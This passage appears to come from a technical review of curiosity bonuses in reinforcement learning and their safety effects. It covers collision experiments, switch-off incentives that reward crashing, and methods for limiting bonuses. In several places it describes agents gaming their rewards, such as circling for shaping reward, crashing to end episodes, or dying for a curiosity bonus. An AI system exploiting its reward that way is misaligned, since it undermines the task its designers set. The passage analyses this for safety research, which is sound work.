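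An agent misses the rest of the level if it dies in the pit, or if it simply stays away from the pit. The agent that reached 11 levels in Burda and colleagues' work had far more training and a different policy-training algorithm. They do not report how many times it died before getting that far.

Where an agent practises can affect how far it gets. An agent trained on the first Mario level and then on the second covered an average distance of 466 on the second. An agent trained only on the second level averaged 400 after the same amount of training there, and 456 after more training than the other agent had received on both levels combined. Pathak and colleagues suggest that basic skills such as jumping and killing enemies are much more dangerous to learn on the second level. Berseth and colleagues found that adding a novelty bonus to SMiRL helped the simulated robot learn to walk on the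 treadmill and stay on it for longer, but brought no further benefit on the cliff or the pedestal.

An undated personal project called *courage-rl* takes the reply further and rewards an agent for actions that are dangerous but survivable. In one test, a safe path led to a reward of 1 and a maze full of lava led to a reward of 10. The agent trained with PPO alone collected the 1 and never found the 10, while the agent trained with PPO and the courage bonus learned to collect the 10. In another test, agents learned to drive a car along a wide road and then had to drive along a narrow one. Both agents succeeded every time on the wide road, but on the narrow one the agent with the bonus succeeded 22% of the time and the one without it 2%.

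This is weak evidence. The project page does not give the number of runs behind the results, and two of its four experiments are unfinished. The project's bonus also rewards danger directly, which a curiosity bonus does not. The agent in the lava maze "died a lot" before it learned, which is acceptable only because the deaths were simulated. A 22% success rate would be too low for a vehicle carrying passengers.

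A driving system can also use the same prediction error in the opposite way. *Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a car with a danger signal, which the paper calls fear, and a threshold τ for how much of it the system tolerates:

τ = τ_max − ρ(C) × (τ_max − τ_min)

C is the distance between the state that the car's model predicted and the state that followed, and ρ is C scaled using a running average of recent values. If the threshold τ can range from 0.2 to 0.8, it is 0.8 in a perfectly familiar situation (ρ = 0) and 0.2 in a very surprising one (ρ = 1). A lower threshold makes a safety intervention more likely, so surprise makes this car more cautious. As its model learns to predict a situation, interventions there become less likely.

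## What happened when curious agents were trained to misbehave?

Researchers at Jackson State University trained agents using PPO with ICM and deliberately made the curiosity bonus very strong. Some of those agents hit walls and objects hundreds of times within minutes. The experiments do not show that curiosity caused the collisions, because the worst agents had trained only briefly and had not learned their tasks. Studies that compared similar agents with and without a curiosity bonus mostly found fewer collisions among agents with the bonus.

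### Eight cases in three environments

Rosser and Abed (2021), in *Curiosity-Driven Reinforced Learning of Undesired Actions in Autonomous Intelligent Agents*, set out to create misbehaving agents on purpose, so that they could work out when a human overseer should step in. They presented results from Hallway, one of the sample environments in Unity's ML-Agents toolkit. Rosser, Walters and colleagues (2023), in *Implementation of Strangely Behaving Intelligent Agents to Determine Human Intervention*, reported a larger set of experiments in three environments:

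- In PushBlock, the agent pushes a block onto a marked area.
- In Hallway, it sees a coloured block and has to go to the goal of the same colour.
- In Pyramids, the task that Juliani used to test ICM, it has to reach the brick from the top of a pyramid.

All three are walled platforms. Rosser and colleagues combined four curiosity strengths with two sets of rewards and penalties, which gave eight cases per environment:

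| Curiosity strength | Small reward, large penalty | Large reward, small penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Off (0.01 in Pyramids) | Case 1 | Case 2 |
| 0.1 | Case 3 | Case 4 |
| 1.0 | Case 5 | Case 6 |
| 10 | Case 7 | Case 8 |

In Hallway, cases 5 and 6 are swapped. The small and large rewards were 0.5 and 50 in PushBlock, 1 and 100 in Hallway, and 2 and 200 in Pyramids. The small and large penalties were −1 and −100 in both Hallway and Pyramids. Hallway also had a penalty of −0.1 in every case. The list of settings gives no penalties for PushBlock. A curiosity strength of 10 is 100 times the maximum Unity recommends.

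Rosser and colleagues do not explain what triggered the penalties. For the standard environments, they describe only a small penalty for every step, and they introduce a collision penalty later, as a remedy. The agents in the eight cases may therefore have received no extra penalty for hitting a wall.

Each training program ran 15 copies of its environment and stopped after 150,000 steps. The researchers then let the trained agent play for 60, 180 and 300 seconds and counted its goals and collisions. They combined the two counts into a goal-to-collision ratio, or GC-Ratio:

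GC-Ratio = goals / (goals + collisions + 0.001)

The 0.001 prevents division by zero. An agent with nine goals and one collision scores about 0.9, and an agent with no goals scores zero however few collisions it has. The agent did not observe any of these counts.

### Hundreds of collisions and almost no goals

Rosser and colleagues published counts for the seven cases with the most collisions. The figures are averages over the three play sessions:

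| Environment and case | Curiosity strength | Reward | Goals | Collisions | GC-Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PushBlock 2 | Off | 50 | 14.3 | 8.67 | 0.69 |
| PushBlock 3 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 45 | 34.33 | 0.71 |
| Hallway 4 | 0.1 | 100 | 0 | 166 | 0.001 |
| Hallway 6 | 1.0 | 1 | 0 | 439 | 0.001 |
| Hallway 7 | 10 | 1 | 0 | 611 | 0.001 |
| Pyramids 7 | 10 | 2 | 0 | 372 | 0.001 |
| Pyramids 8 | 10 | 200 | 0.334 | 283 | 0.002 |

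Sessions averaged 180 seconds, so if the counter tracked a single agent, the agent in Hallway case 7 collided more than three times a second. For comparison, the researchers ran the trained agents that come with Unity's toolkit 30 times in each environment. Those agents averaged 78.6 goals and 4.1 collisions in PushBlock, 52 goals and 2.57 collisions in Hallway, and 10.4 goals and 14.6 collisions in Pyramids.

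Rosser and colleagues also watched the agents play. They describe the behaviour in Pyramids as reckless or dangerous, and in Hallway as aloof, timid or hesitant. In PushBlock, curiosity seemed to have little or no effect, probably because the task is simple. The agent hit the wall only occasionally, while pushing its block towards the goal.

These descriptions do not match the counts well, because two of the "hesitant" Hallway agents had more collisions than either of the "reckless" Pyramids agents. An agent that keeps scraping along a wall might look timid and still register a collision every moment. A light scrape also counts the same as a crash at full speed, so the count is a poor measure of how much damage a real robot would do.

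### Did curiosity cause the collisions?

The design pairs each curiosity strength with both sets of rewards and penalties, which allows some fair comparisons. However, the published counts cover only seven of the 24 cases. For the other 17, readers can infer only that the agents collided less often.

The Pyramids results fit the idea that strong curiosity causes collisions. Both agents with a curiosity strength of 10 are on the list, and no agent with a lower strength is.

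In Hallway, the effect of curiosity strength depended on the rewards. With the small reward and the large penalty, collisions rose from 439 at a strength of 1.0 to 611 at 10, and the agent with 0.1 was not on the list. With the large reward and the small penalty, the pattern was reversed. The agent with 0.1 was on the list, with 166 collisions, and the agents with 1.0 and 10 were not.

The PushBlock results do not support a link between strong curiosity bonuses and frequent collisions. One of the two high-collision agents had no curiosity bonus, and the other had a bonus strength of 0.1, which is within Unity's range. Neither had a strength of 10, though other PushBlock agents did.

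The sizes of the reward and penalty always changed together, so their separate effects remain unknown. Rosser and colleagues saved one trained network per case, and they do not report repeating the training with different random seeds or running significance tests. Playing the same network three times shows how much its behaviour varies, but a second training run might have produced a quite different agent.

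A more basic problem is that most of these agents had not learned their tasks. The five agents listed for Hallway and Pyramids reached only one goal between them in 15 play sessions. An agent that has learned nothing will also bump into walls, so we cannot tell how many of the 611 collisions came from curiosity without collision counts for an untrained agent.

Later results in the same paper make short training a likely explanation. To test their remedies, Rosser and colleagues trained new agents for much longer, up to 10 million steps in PushBlock, and included agents without any remedy for comparison. The comparison agent labelled Hallway case 4 averaged 46.2 goals and 6 collisions, while the earlier agent had no goals and 166 collisions. The one labelled Pyramids case 7 averaged 8.6 goals and 17.6 collisions, while the earlier agent had no goals and 372 collisions. If the labels are right,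 the Pyramids agent still had a curiosity strength of 10. The researchers had also extended the agents' sensors and actions, so training time may not explain the whole improvement, but most of the collisions disappeared with curiosity left on and no remedy in place.

### Reward curves as a warning sign

Rosser and Abed wanted a signal for when a human should intervene, so they looked for patterns in the statistics the program records during training. They found a correlation of −0.96 between an agent's total reward and the length of its episodes. They took this as confirmation that agents need less time for tasks they have mastered.

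Much of this correlation follows from how the reward works. With a charge c for each step, the total for an episode of T steps that ends at the goal is:

total reward = goal reward − c × T

If every episode ended at the goal, the total would fall in a straight line as episodes got longer, and the correlation would be exactly −1 whether the agent was careful or careless.

Rosser and Abed also found that the reward of misbehaving agents swung up and down rapidly during training, and they concluded that such oscillation indicates misbehaviour. The idea is attractive because an overseer could watch a single curve instead of hours of video.

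The later results weaken it. Rosser and colleagues list a growing, rapidly fluctuating reward in Hallway cases 4 and 6 and Pyramids case 8, but not in Hallway case 7 or Pyramids case 7, the cases with the most collisions in each environment. They also acknowledge that some fluctuation is normal in reinforcement learning and that they expected more with strong curiosity.

The size of the rewards could also cause swings. If the program averages ten episodes for each point on the curve and a success earns a reward of 100, one success more or fewer moves the average by 10, even if the agent's behaviour has hardly changed. A useful alarm would not go off for safe agents, but the researchers do not report how often this one would have done so.

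### Four attempts to reduce collisions

Rosser and colleagues then tried four remedies:

- **Collision penalty:** the agent loses 1 point when it hits anything other than the goal.
- **Switch-off:** the episode ends as soon as the agent hits such an object.
- **GC-Ratio condition:** the size of the reward depends on whether the agent's GC-Ratio is above or below 0.7.
- **Correlation condition:** the agent gets a large reward if a correlation, recomputed every 11 episodes, is below −0.7, and a small reward otherwise.

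They added the remedies on top of one another. The switch-off agents also had the collision penalty, and the agents with either reward condition had both the penalty and the switch-off. These are the averages over five runs, written as goals / collisions / GC-Ratio:

| Remedy | PushBlock | Hallway | Pyramids |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 118 / 7 / 0.94 | 46.2 / 6 / 0.89 | 8.6 / 17.6 / 0.33 |
| Collision penalty | 98.4 / 3.2 / 0.97 | 38.2 / 4.4 / 0.90 | 0.4 / 10 / 0.20 |
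| Penalty + switch-off | 70.6 / 12 / 0.83 | 44.6 / 1.6 / 0.97 | 0.4 / 0 / 0.40 |
| Both + GC-Ratio condition | 106 / 0.4 / 0.997 | 37.8 / 0.4 / 0.99 | 0.4 / 0.6 / 0.20 |
| Both + correlation condition | 61.2 / 0.4 / 0.99 | 48.4 / 0.4 / 0.99 | 0.4 / 0.4 / 0.40 |

In PushBlock and Hallway, both reward conditions brought collisions close to zero. The best overall result was in PushBlock, where agents in the GC-Ratio condition kept 106 of their 118 goals and cut collisions from 7 to 0.4.

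In Pyramids, the remedies mostly stopped the agents from doing the task. An average of 0.4 goals means two goals in five runs. The best GC-Ratio, 0.40, is the average of two runs with one goal and no collisions, which each score almost 1, and three runs with no goals, which score 0. The toolkit's own trained agent had nearly the same ratio, 0.41, but reached 10.4 goals. Rosser and colleagues suggest that the agents had learned caution and ran out of time, but with so few goals, it seems more likely that they had stopped pursuing goals.

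The set-up makes these results hard to read as remedies for curiosity. Rosser and colleagues write in one place that the five agents correspond to cases 1 to 5, but the headings above their results label PushBlock as case 2, Hallway as case 4 and Pyramids as case 7. If the headings are right, the PushBlock agent had no curiosity bonus to begin with, and the Hallway agent had one within Unity's recommended range.

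The GC-Ratio condition also appears in two opposite versions. The agent receives the big reward when its ratio is below 0.7 according to the description of the method, but above 0.7 according to the summary of the experiments. The first version would let an agent increase its reward by crashing often enough to keep its ratio low. The low collision counts suggest that the researchers used the second, but anyone repeating the experiment would need to check the code.

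The correlation condition has a different weakness. Rosser and colleagues do not specify which two quantities it compares, though presumably these are reward and episode length. If so, the deduction from reward at each step pushes the correlation towards −1 whether or not the agent is safe. In that case, the low number of collisions under this condition may be due to the penalty and the switch-off, which those agents also had.

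### How a switch-off can reward a crash

Switching an agent off can backfire in the same way as the negative bonuses in episodic curiosity. If the agent's later rewards are mostly negative, ending the episode lets it avoid them.

Suppose the robot in the maze pays 0.0025 per step, the standard charge in PushBlock, and has no prospect of reaching its goal. With a discount factor of 0.99, carrying on indefinitely is worth −0.0025/(1 − 0.99) = −0.25. The table compares this with a crash that ends the episode at once, and adds a robot that pays 0.05 per step:

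| Charge per step | Carrying on | Crash without a penalty | Crash with a penalty of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0025 | −0.25 | 0 | −1 |
| 0.05 | −5 | 0 | −1 |

Without a collision penalty, both robots do better by crashing. A penalty of 1 deters the first robot but not the second, which still loses 4 fewer points by hitting a wall. A curiosity bonus works against this incentive while it lasts. If the second robot also earned a bonus of 0.06 per step, carrying on would be worth +1. Once the maze became familiar and the bonus faded, crashing would be the better choice again.

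Rosser and colleagues conclude by warning about agents that learn to end episodes. They call this a clever strategy during training but a dangerous one in a new environment where the agent cannot force the episode to end. For example, a robot that had learned to escape penalties by driving into a wall would keep driving into walls, even though no reset would follow.

Their PushBlock results could be an example. Adding the switch-off to the collision penalty raised average collisions from 3.2 to 12, even though these agents quickly reached a high and stable reward. The explanation doesn't fit perfectly, because a penalty of 1 should outweigh the saving at the standard charge. In Hallway and Pyramids, the same change reduced collisions. The PushBlock increase could also be due to chance, since there were only five runs and no figures for the spread between them.

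### A crowded scene and a ratio of 0.64

Abdulghani, Abdulghani and colleagues (2023), in *AI Safety Approach for Minimizing Collisions in Autonomous Navigation*, continued the work with a more realistic scene. The agent had to find a box and push it to a goal while seven simulated people walked around, some of them across its path. The researchers again used PPO with ICM. They trained four agents with different network sizes and training lengths, then counted goals and collisions over 30 minutes:

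| Units per layer | Training steps | Goals | Collisions | GC-Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 2 million | 99 | 81 | 0.55 |
| 128 | 5 million | 94 | 134 | 0.41 |
| 256 | 2 million | 101 | 57 | 0.64 |
| 256 | 5 million | 73 | 52 | 0.60 |

The researchers chose the third agent as the best. Their abstract combines its ratio of 0.64 with a fall in collisions "from 134 to 52", but the fourth agent had the 52 collisions, along with a ratio of 0.60 and 28 fewer goals than the third. Even with a ratio of 0.64, the third agent hit something more than once for every two boxes it delivered. Abdulghani and colleagues explain that it stopped avoiding people and obstacles while pushing the box.

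All four agents had a curiosity strength of 1.0, so the experiment cannot show whether curiosity made them safer or more dangerous. Surprisingly, longer training led to more collisions per goal with both network sizes, 1.43 instead of 0.82 with 128 units and 0.71 instead of 0.56 with 256. Four runs, one per agent, are too few to establish a trend, but they show that more training doesn't reliably make a curious agent more careful.

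### The same robot with and without curiosity

A better test would train two agents the same way, give only one a curiosity bonus, and count collisions for both. *SRL-ORCA* (Qin, Qin and colleagues, 2023) included such a comparison for wheeled robots that have to cross shared spaces without a map. The robots trained in a simulated town for 5 million steps, using PPO with or without an ICM bonus at a strength of 0.01. A robot earned 80 points for reaching its target, and lost 40 for hitting an obstacle and 15 for hitting another robot.

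The researchers then tested eight robots at a time at a crossroads and at an intersection with awkwardly shaped obstacles:

| Outcome | Crossroads, no curiosity | Crossroads, curiosity | Intersection, no curiosity | Intersection, curiosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 54.7% | 58.0% | 75.2% | 84.0% |
| Hit another robot | 38.0% | 38.7% | 21.5% | 10.7% |
| Hit an obstacle | 5.3% | 1.3% | 3.3% | 5.3% |
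| All collisions | 43.3% | 40.0% | 24.8% | 16.0% |

Curiosity reduced the overall collision rate by about a third at the intersection and slightly at the crossroads, but collisions with obstacles rose at the intersection. In a test without the rewards for moving towards the target, curiosity raised the success rate at the intersection from 37.2% to 75.0%, but Qin and colleagues do not break down the failures by type.

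These rates describe robots that have finished training. In the version without guiding rewards, the curious robots earned less reward from the environment than the others for the first 2.7 million steps, which Qin and colleagues attribute to more active exploration. The remaining rewards included penalties for collisions, so the curious robots may have crashed more often during that period. They may also only have taken longer or reached fewer targets, and the reward curve does not separate these possibilities.

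In *Improving robot navigation in crowded environments using intrinsic rewards*, Martinez-Baselga, Riazuelo and Montano (2023) tested whether a robot could cross a room with ten simulated people who did not see it or step aside. The robot received a reward of 0.25 for reaching its goal, a penalty of 0.25 for a collision, and a smaller penalty for coming within 0.2 metres of a person. The researchers added an ICM bonus with a strength of 0.01 to an existing algorithm, SG-D3QN. After 10,000 training episodes, they tested each robot 1,000 times on each of two maps.

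With curiosity, success rose from 94.0% to 96.8% on one map (failures fell from 60 to 32) and from 94.8% to 97.0% on the other (failures fell from 52 to 30). Differences this large are unlikely to come from the choice of test episodes alone. But the published table compares only one trained robot of each kind. The researchers also tried several settings for the bonus and kept the best, which favours the curious robot.

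Their explanation is that curiosity helps the robot learn to pass close to people safely, rather than making it reckless. The original robot explores by occasionally acting at random, and it soon keeps away from people because states near them look unrewarding, so it never learns to do this. The curious robot keeps visiting uncertain states near people until it can predict what will happen there. Its time on a test route rose from 11.8 seconds to 25 seconds halfway through training, then fell to 9.2 seconds after training.

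Although this practice might be expected to cause more accidents, Martinez-Baselga and colleagues plotted success during training for three other navigation algorithms, and the versions with ICM succeeded more often at almost every point. That is the best sign in these studies that a curiosity bonus can reduce failures during training as well as afterwards. The bonus was small, though, and the task reward already penalized collisions and depended on whether the robot was getting closer to its goal.

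Agents built on language models offer a more distant comparison. *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents* (2026) describes an intrinsic penalty that makes such agents repeat themselves less and explore more widely. In scenes they had trained on, agents trained without the penalty made 9.87 more invalid actions per episode after the first one, while agents trained with it made 4.65. In new scenes, the figures were 10.12 and 5.09. Because an invalid action is one the environment does not allow, these counts measure wasted attempts rather than damage.

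### When a penalty alone stops the robot

Two other robot studies found that a collision penalty on its own can lead an agent to avoid collisions at the expense of its task. *Embodied Visual Navigation with Automatic Curriculum Learning in Real Environments* (2020) describes a navigation agent that lost points for collisions and gained points for reaching places some distance from everywhere it had already been in that episode. Without this exploration bonus, the agent learned to spin in place, which avoided collisions but never reached the target. The Pyramids agents may have learned a similar habit after Rosser and colleagues added their collision penalty.

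Huang, Zambelli and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Gentle Object Manipulation with Curiosity-Driven Deep Reinforcement Learning*, worked with a robot hand that had to press a block with a force of at least 5 newtons. They measured harm as impact, m, the increase in force on a sensor from one step to the next. The penalty grows faster than the impact:

penalty = −m × (1 − a), where a = 1 / (1 + e^(2(m − 2)))

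The term *a* measures how acceptable the impact is. An impact of 0.5 newtons subtracts about 0.02 points and one of 5 newtons subtracts about 5 points, so ten times the impact brings roughly 200 times the penalty.

With this penalty and the task reward, the hand learned to touch nothing. It ran into the penalty long before it first earned the task reward, so avoiding contact looked like the best policy. Adding a bonus for surprising movements got the hand to make contact again, but Huang and colleagues got better results with a bonus for surprise about the penalty. They trained five networks to predict the size of the penalty, and rewarded the hand when the networks' combined prediction was wrong.

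The researchers multiplied the surprise bonus by a second acceptability term, which falls towards zero as the penalty grows. The hand could therefore still earn a bonus for an unfamiliar light touch, but almost none for an unfamiliar hard blow. Using raw surprise as the bonus would have made a violent impact acceptable whenever the networks failed to predict it.

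## Can the bonus be limited so that it does not override the task?

A designer can keep a curiosity bonus from overriding the task, but putting a cap on the bonus at each step is not enough. If the agent can collect a bonus of b at every step without end, the discounted total is:

b + γb + γ²b + … = b / (1 − γ)

With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, a bonus of b = 0.02 collected at every step has a discounted total of 2. If the robot is next to a charging dock worth 1, and docking ends the episode, it would do better to keep collecting the bonus and never dock. With γ = 0.999, the same bonus totals 20. Even a bonus that starts at 0.02 and shrinks by 1% each time the robot collects it totals 0.02/(1 − 0.99 × 0.99), or about 1.005, with γ = 0.99, which is slightly more than the dock is worth.

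### Clipping and scaling

Clipping replaces any bonus above a cap with the cap itself, which works well against a single large surprise. In the stairwell example with non-episodic returns, a first fall gave a bonus of 0.5 and had a total value of 0.698, compared with 0.446 for turning back. A cap of 0.05 reduces the fall's value to 0.05 + 0.99 × 0.2 = 0.248, so the robot turns back from the start.

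Clipping is much less effective against a small bonus that never runs out, such as the one for touching the loose cable. For the dock to be worth more than an endless bonus, the cap has to be below (1 − γ) times the dock's discounted value. That is about 0.0037 if the dock is 100 steps away and 0.0003 if it is 350 steps away, and the designer often doesn't know the distance. A cap that low also gives the same bonus for a mild surprise as for a large one, so the bonus no longer directs the agent to the least familiar places. Until the agent finds some task reward, a lower cap may not reduce the bonus's influence on the agent, because normalising the advantages scales small bonuses back up.

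Dividing the bonus by a running standard deviation, as Burda and colleagues did for random network distillation (RND), does not cap it. As the prediction errors shrink, the division also scales the bonus back up.

To limit the bonus the agent receives, clipping has to come after the bonus is divided by its standard deviation. If a bonus is clipped at 0.0037 and then divided by a standard deviation of 0.01, the agent receives 0.37. Burda and colleagues also clip RND's normalised observations to between −5 and 5, but this limits the input to the networks, not the bonus.

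### Fading the bonus out

Another option is to reduce the curiosity strength during training. In Policy-Invariant Explicit Shaping (PIES), a method Behboudian and colleagues published in 2022, the strength falls linearly to zero before training ends. From then on, the agent learns from the task reward alone, so the bonus no longer affects which policy is best.

The guarantee applies only once the strength is close to zero. At half strength, the endless bonus of 0.02 is still worth 1, as much as a dock right beside the robot. A dock 100 steps away is worth more than the bonus only once the strength falls below about 18% of its starting value. The agent may not have found the goal yet if the strength falls too early, and it may not have time to unlearn habits it learned from the bonus if the strength falls too late.

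Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, tested a long final phase without curiosity by training PPO agents on *Montezuma's Revenge* with an RND bonus that reached zero halfway through training. The agents did well at first, but their scores dropped rapidly as the halfway point approached and never recovered. Over 20 runs, they ended with lower scores than agents that kept the full bonus, although the difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.059). The early success probably came from the lower curiosity strength, since the default strength of 1 seems too high for this game.

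A final training phase without the bonus removes only habits that reduce task reward. If the robot has learned to scrape past a shelf on its way to the dock, and the scraping neither slows it down nor lowers its score, training on the task reward does not discourage the habit.

### Letting the task reward set the balance

No single curiosity strength suits every task. Chen, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization*, searched for good strengths for RND in six Atari games. The bonus roughly matched the game's own reward at a strength of 5 in *Venture* and 388 in *Enduro*. The best strength may also change during training, as the agent moves from looking for rewards to collecting them.

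Their solution, Extrinsic-Intrinsic Policy Optimization (EIPO), adjusts the balance automatically. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* explains that the usual weighted sum can be read as a constrained problem, in which the agent maximises task reward while collecting at least a certain amount of exploration reward. EIPO constrains the task reward instead. It maximises the sum of task reward and bonus, on the condition that the final policy earns as much task reward as the best possible policy for the task.

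Nobody knows in advance how much the best policy would earn, so EIPO trains a second policy on the task reward alone and uses it for comparison. The *mixed* policy learns from both rewards, with a multiplier α that changes during training:

reward for the mixed policy = (1 + α) × extrinsic reward + curiosity bonus

α ← α − step size × (task return of mixed policy − task return of task-only policy)

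α rises when the mixed policy earns less task reward than the task-only policy, and falls when the mixed policy earns more. A higher α reduces the relative weight of the bonus. For the robot beside the dock, α must exceed 1 before docking is worth more than the endless bonus of 2. With the dock 100 steps away, α must exceed about 4.4.

Training alternates between two stages. In one, the task-only policy collects data and the mixed policy learns from it. In the other, the mixed policy collects data and the task-only policy learns from it. EIPO switches stages when the current one stops making progress, and updates α after each stage that trains the mixed policy. Learning from another policy's data works only if the two policies behave similarly, so EIPO uses PPO's clipped objective to discourage large differences between them.

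Chen and colleagues first tried this in a small grid world. A spot at the top gave the agent 1 point for every step it spent there, and a corridor at the bottom contained dots that moved to new random places in every episode. Over five runs, the dots distracted the RND agent, which earned less than an agent without a bonus. The EIPO agent earned more than either. Its α fell for about the first 500,000 steps, levelled off as the agent found the reward, and rose after about a million steps.

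They then trained agents on 61 Atari games, with at least five runs per game. To compare two methods, they estimated the probability that a run of one scores higher than a run of the other, counting ties as half. For RND against PPO without a bonus, this was 0.49, so adding curiosity was no better than a coin toss. For EIPO against PPO it was 0.65, and for EIPO against an RND bonus that faded on a fixed schedule it was 0.59. These are some of the mean scores:

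| Game | PPO alone | With RND | With fading RND | With EIPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *James Bond* | 13,416 | 3,972 | 12,322 | 15,352 |
| *Star Gunner* | 21,036 | 16,395 | 32,326 | 50,798 |
| *Montezuma's Revenge* | 0.2 | 2,280 | 2,217 | 2,485 |
| *Venture* | 102 | 1,150 | 1,452 | 1,146 |
| *Gopher* | 5,544 | 13,036 | 11,035 | 4,929 |
| *Crazy Climber* | 151,203 | 147,677 | 140,334 | 137,036 |

In *James Bond*, RND lowered the agent's score by 70%. EIPO recovered the entire loss, and fading the bonus recovered most of it. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, fading lowered the score very little, unlike in the 2025 experiment, which used a different schedule. EIPO's mean score was about 11% lower than PPO's in *Gopher* and 9% lower in *Crazy Climber*, although Chen and colleagues write that EIPO matches or beats PPO in every game. Differences of that size could be due to chance, but in *Gopher* EIPO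 also lost the large gain that RND had brought.

The evidence for using EIPO with ICM is weaker. A preliminary test on six games, with settings chosen for RND, showed less consistent gains. This matters for safety because ICM can reward failure. In *Kaboom*, the screen flashes a rapid sequence of bright colours when the player dies. ICM predicts these flashes badly, so the agent gets a large bonus for dying. EIPO narrowed the resulting gap in score. But it never removes the bonus from the sum, however large α becomes, and in *Enduro* it could not suppress ICM's bonus enough to keep up with plain PPO.

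### Rewards that cancel out

Potential-based shaping takes a different approach: it adds extra rewards whose total is the same whatever the agent does. The method comes from a 1999 paper by Ng, Harada and Russell. A designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its *potential*, such as an estimate of how close it is to the goal. For moving from s to s′, the agent receives:

extra reward = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

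The agent gains reward by moving to a state with a higher potential and loses reward when it leaves. The loss matters because rewarding progress alone can go badly wrong. Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation*, describe an agent that was rewarded for riding a simulated bicycle towards a goal. It learned to ride in small circles, collecting the reward repeatedly without ever reaching the goal.

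When we add up the extra rewards over an episode of N steps, almost everything cancels:

(γΦ₁ − Φ₀) + γ(γΦ₂ − Φ₁) + γ²(γΦ₃ − Φ₂) + … = γᴺΦ_N − Φ₀

The sum telescopes: every potential except the first and last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these terms cancel. If the last potential is zero, the total is −Φ₀, which depends only on where the agent started.

For example, suppose γ = 0.9 and the robot starts in a state with a potential of 2. One route takes it through states with potentials of 5 and 3 before the episode ends. The extra rewards are 2.5, −2.3 and −3, and their discounted sum is 2.5 − 2.07 − 2.43 = −2. A shorter route through a single state with a potential of 4 gives extra rewards of 1.6 and −4, whose discounted sum is also −2. Because the shaping changes the value of both routes by the same amount, the route that is better for the task is still better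 overall.

Without the condition on the last potential, the robot would get more reward for ending the episode in a final state with a higher potential. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) restates this condition and adds that the guarantee still holds if the potentials change during training. This is useful for curiosity because what surprises the agent changes as it learns.

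### Paying a bonus and taking it back

Forbes and colleagues found a way to convert a curiosity bonus into a difference between potentials. In their method, Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation (PBIM), the agent receives its bonuses as usual until the last step of the episode. PBIM then subtracts all the earlier bonuses from the reward, each scaled up to make up for the discounting since the agent received it. The discounted bonuses add up to zero in every episode, so they can't change which policy is best.

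The conversion works for any bonus that does not depend on the agent's later actions. ICM and RND qualify because they calculate the bonus from what has already happened. Empowerment generally does not qualify because it depends on what the agent could do next. *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (2024), which first presented the method, claims that an agent that has converged to an optimal policy cannot "hack" a converted bonus by collecting it at the expense of the task.

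A bonus that totals zero can still help because the agent receives it before learning about the deduction that cancels it. Until the value function has learned to predict that deduction, the agent is drawn to unfamiliar places. The delay can also mislead the agent, since the large deduction makes the end of an episode look bad even when the episode ends at the goal. A normalised version of PBIM therefore subtracts the average bonus at each step, so that the final deduction is zero on average.

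Generalized Reward Matching (GRM) extends the idea by letting the designer choose when to subtract each bonus from the agent's reward, for instance 1 or 10 steps after the agent receives it.

Forbes and colleagues tested these methods with PPO in DoorKey, a grid world where the agent has to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal for a reward of 1. They added a bonus of 0.025/n for the nth visit to a state in the same episode. The counts restart every episode, so the bonus never fades over training. It also rewards delay. With γ = 0.995, an agent next to the goal loses 0.005 by waiting one step, but earns a bonus of 0.0125 if it has visited its current square only once.

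| Reward | Training steps to converge | Average episode length |
|---|---|---|
| No bonus | Did not converge | 634.8 |
| Ordinary bonus | 6.07 million | 62.0 |
| PBIM, normalised | 1.26 million | 51.2 |
| PBIM, not normalised | Did not converge | 634.7 |
| GRM, 10 steps, normalised | 1.19 million | 38.0 |
| GRM, 1 step, normalised | 1.67 million | 37.5 |
| GRM, 1 step, not normalised | 5.86 million | 35.7 |

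The ordinary bonus taught the agent to reach the goal, but with long delays. Repaying the bonus after one or ten steps removed most of the delay. However, PBIM without normalisation learned nothing useful, and the version in the last row also failed when the bonus was slightly smaller (0.02/n). The reported variation is across 16 parallel copies of the environment, so it is a poor guide to how much repeated training runs would differ.

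*BAMDP Shaping* (2024) develops a related form of potential-based reward, in which the potential can depend on both the state the agent is in and what it has learned. It proves that these rewards can avoid reward hacking, including when training produces a learning algorithm instead of a single policy.

### The same methods in a longer game

DoorKey episodes last at most 640 steps, while episodes of *Montezuma's Revenge* can be much longer. In the 2025 study, Forbes and colleagues found that PBIM never scored a point there. They ran each version only once, but the size of the deductions explains the failure. With γ = 0.99, cancelling a bonus of 0.02 after 1,000 steps takes a deduction of 0.02/0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 463 points, which overwhelms everything else the agent is learning. GRM worked best when it cancelled each bonus after one step, but over ten runs it still scored significantly less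 than ordinary RND.

Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Shaping (ADOPS) changes the bonus only when it would alter which action looks better. It uses separate value estimates for the task and for curiosity. If an action is worse for the task than the policy's usual behaviour, ADOPS cuts the bonus just enough to keep the action from looking better overall. If the action is at least as good for the task, ADOPS raises the bonus where necessary, so that curiosity doesn't make the action look worse.

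Suppose the robot at the coin machine expects 0.30 from the task and 0.10 from curiosity, 0.40 in total. Pressing the button delays the robot and lowers the task value to 0.29. The press pays a bonus of 0.02, and the curiosity value afterwards is 0.99 × 0.10 = 0.099. The total for pressing is 0.409, so the robot would press. ADOPS cuts the bonus to just under 0.011, which brings the total to just under 0.40, so the robot still receives a bonus but no longer gains by pressing.

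The proof assumes that the value estimates are accurate and that training doesn't settle on a policy if changing one action in one state would clearly improve it. Early estimates are poor, so the researchers also tested a version that phases in the correction during training. Over 20 runs, this version scored significantly higher than ordinary RND (p = 0.038). All the ADOPS versions did significantly better than PIES. The result supports correcting a bonus instead of removing it, but it comes from one game and one type of bonus, and the test did not include ICM.

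### Harm that costs no task reward

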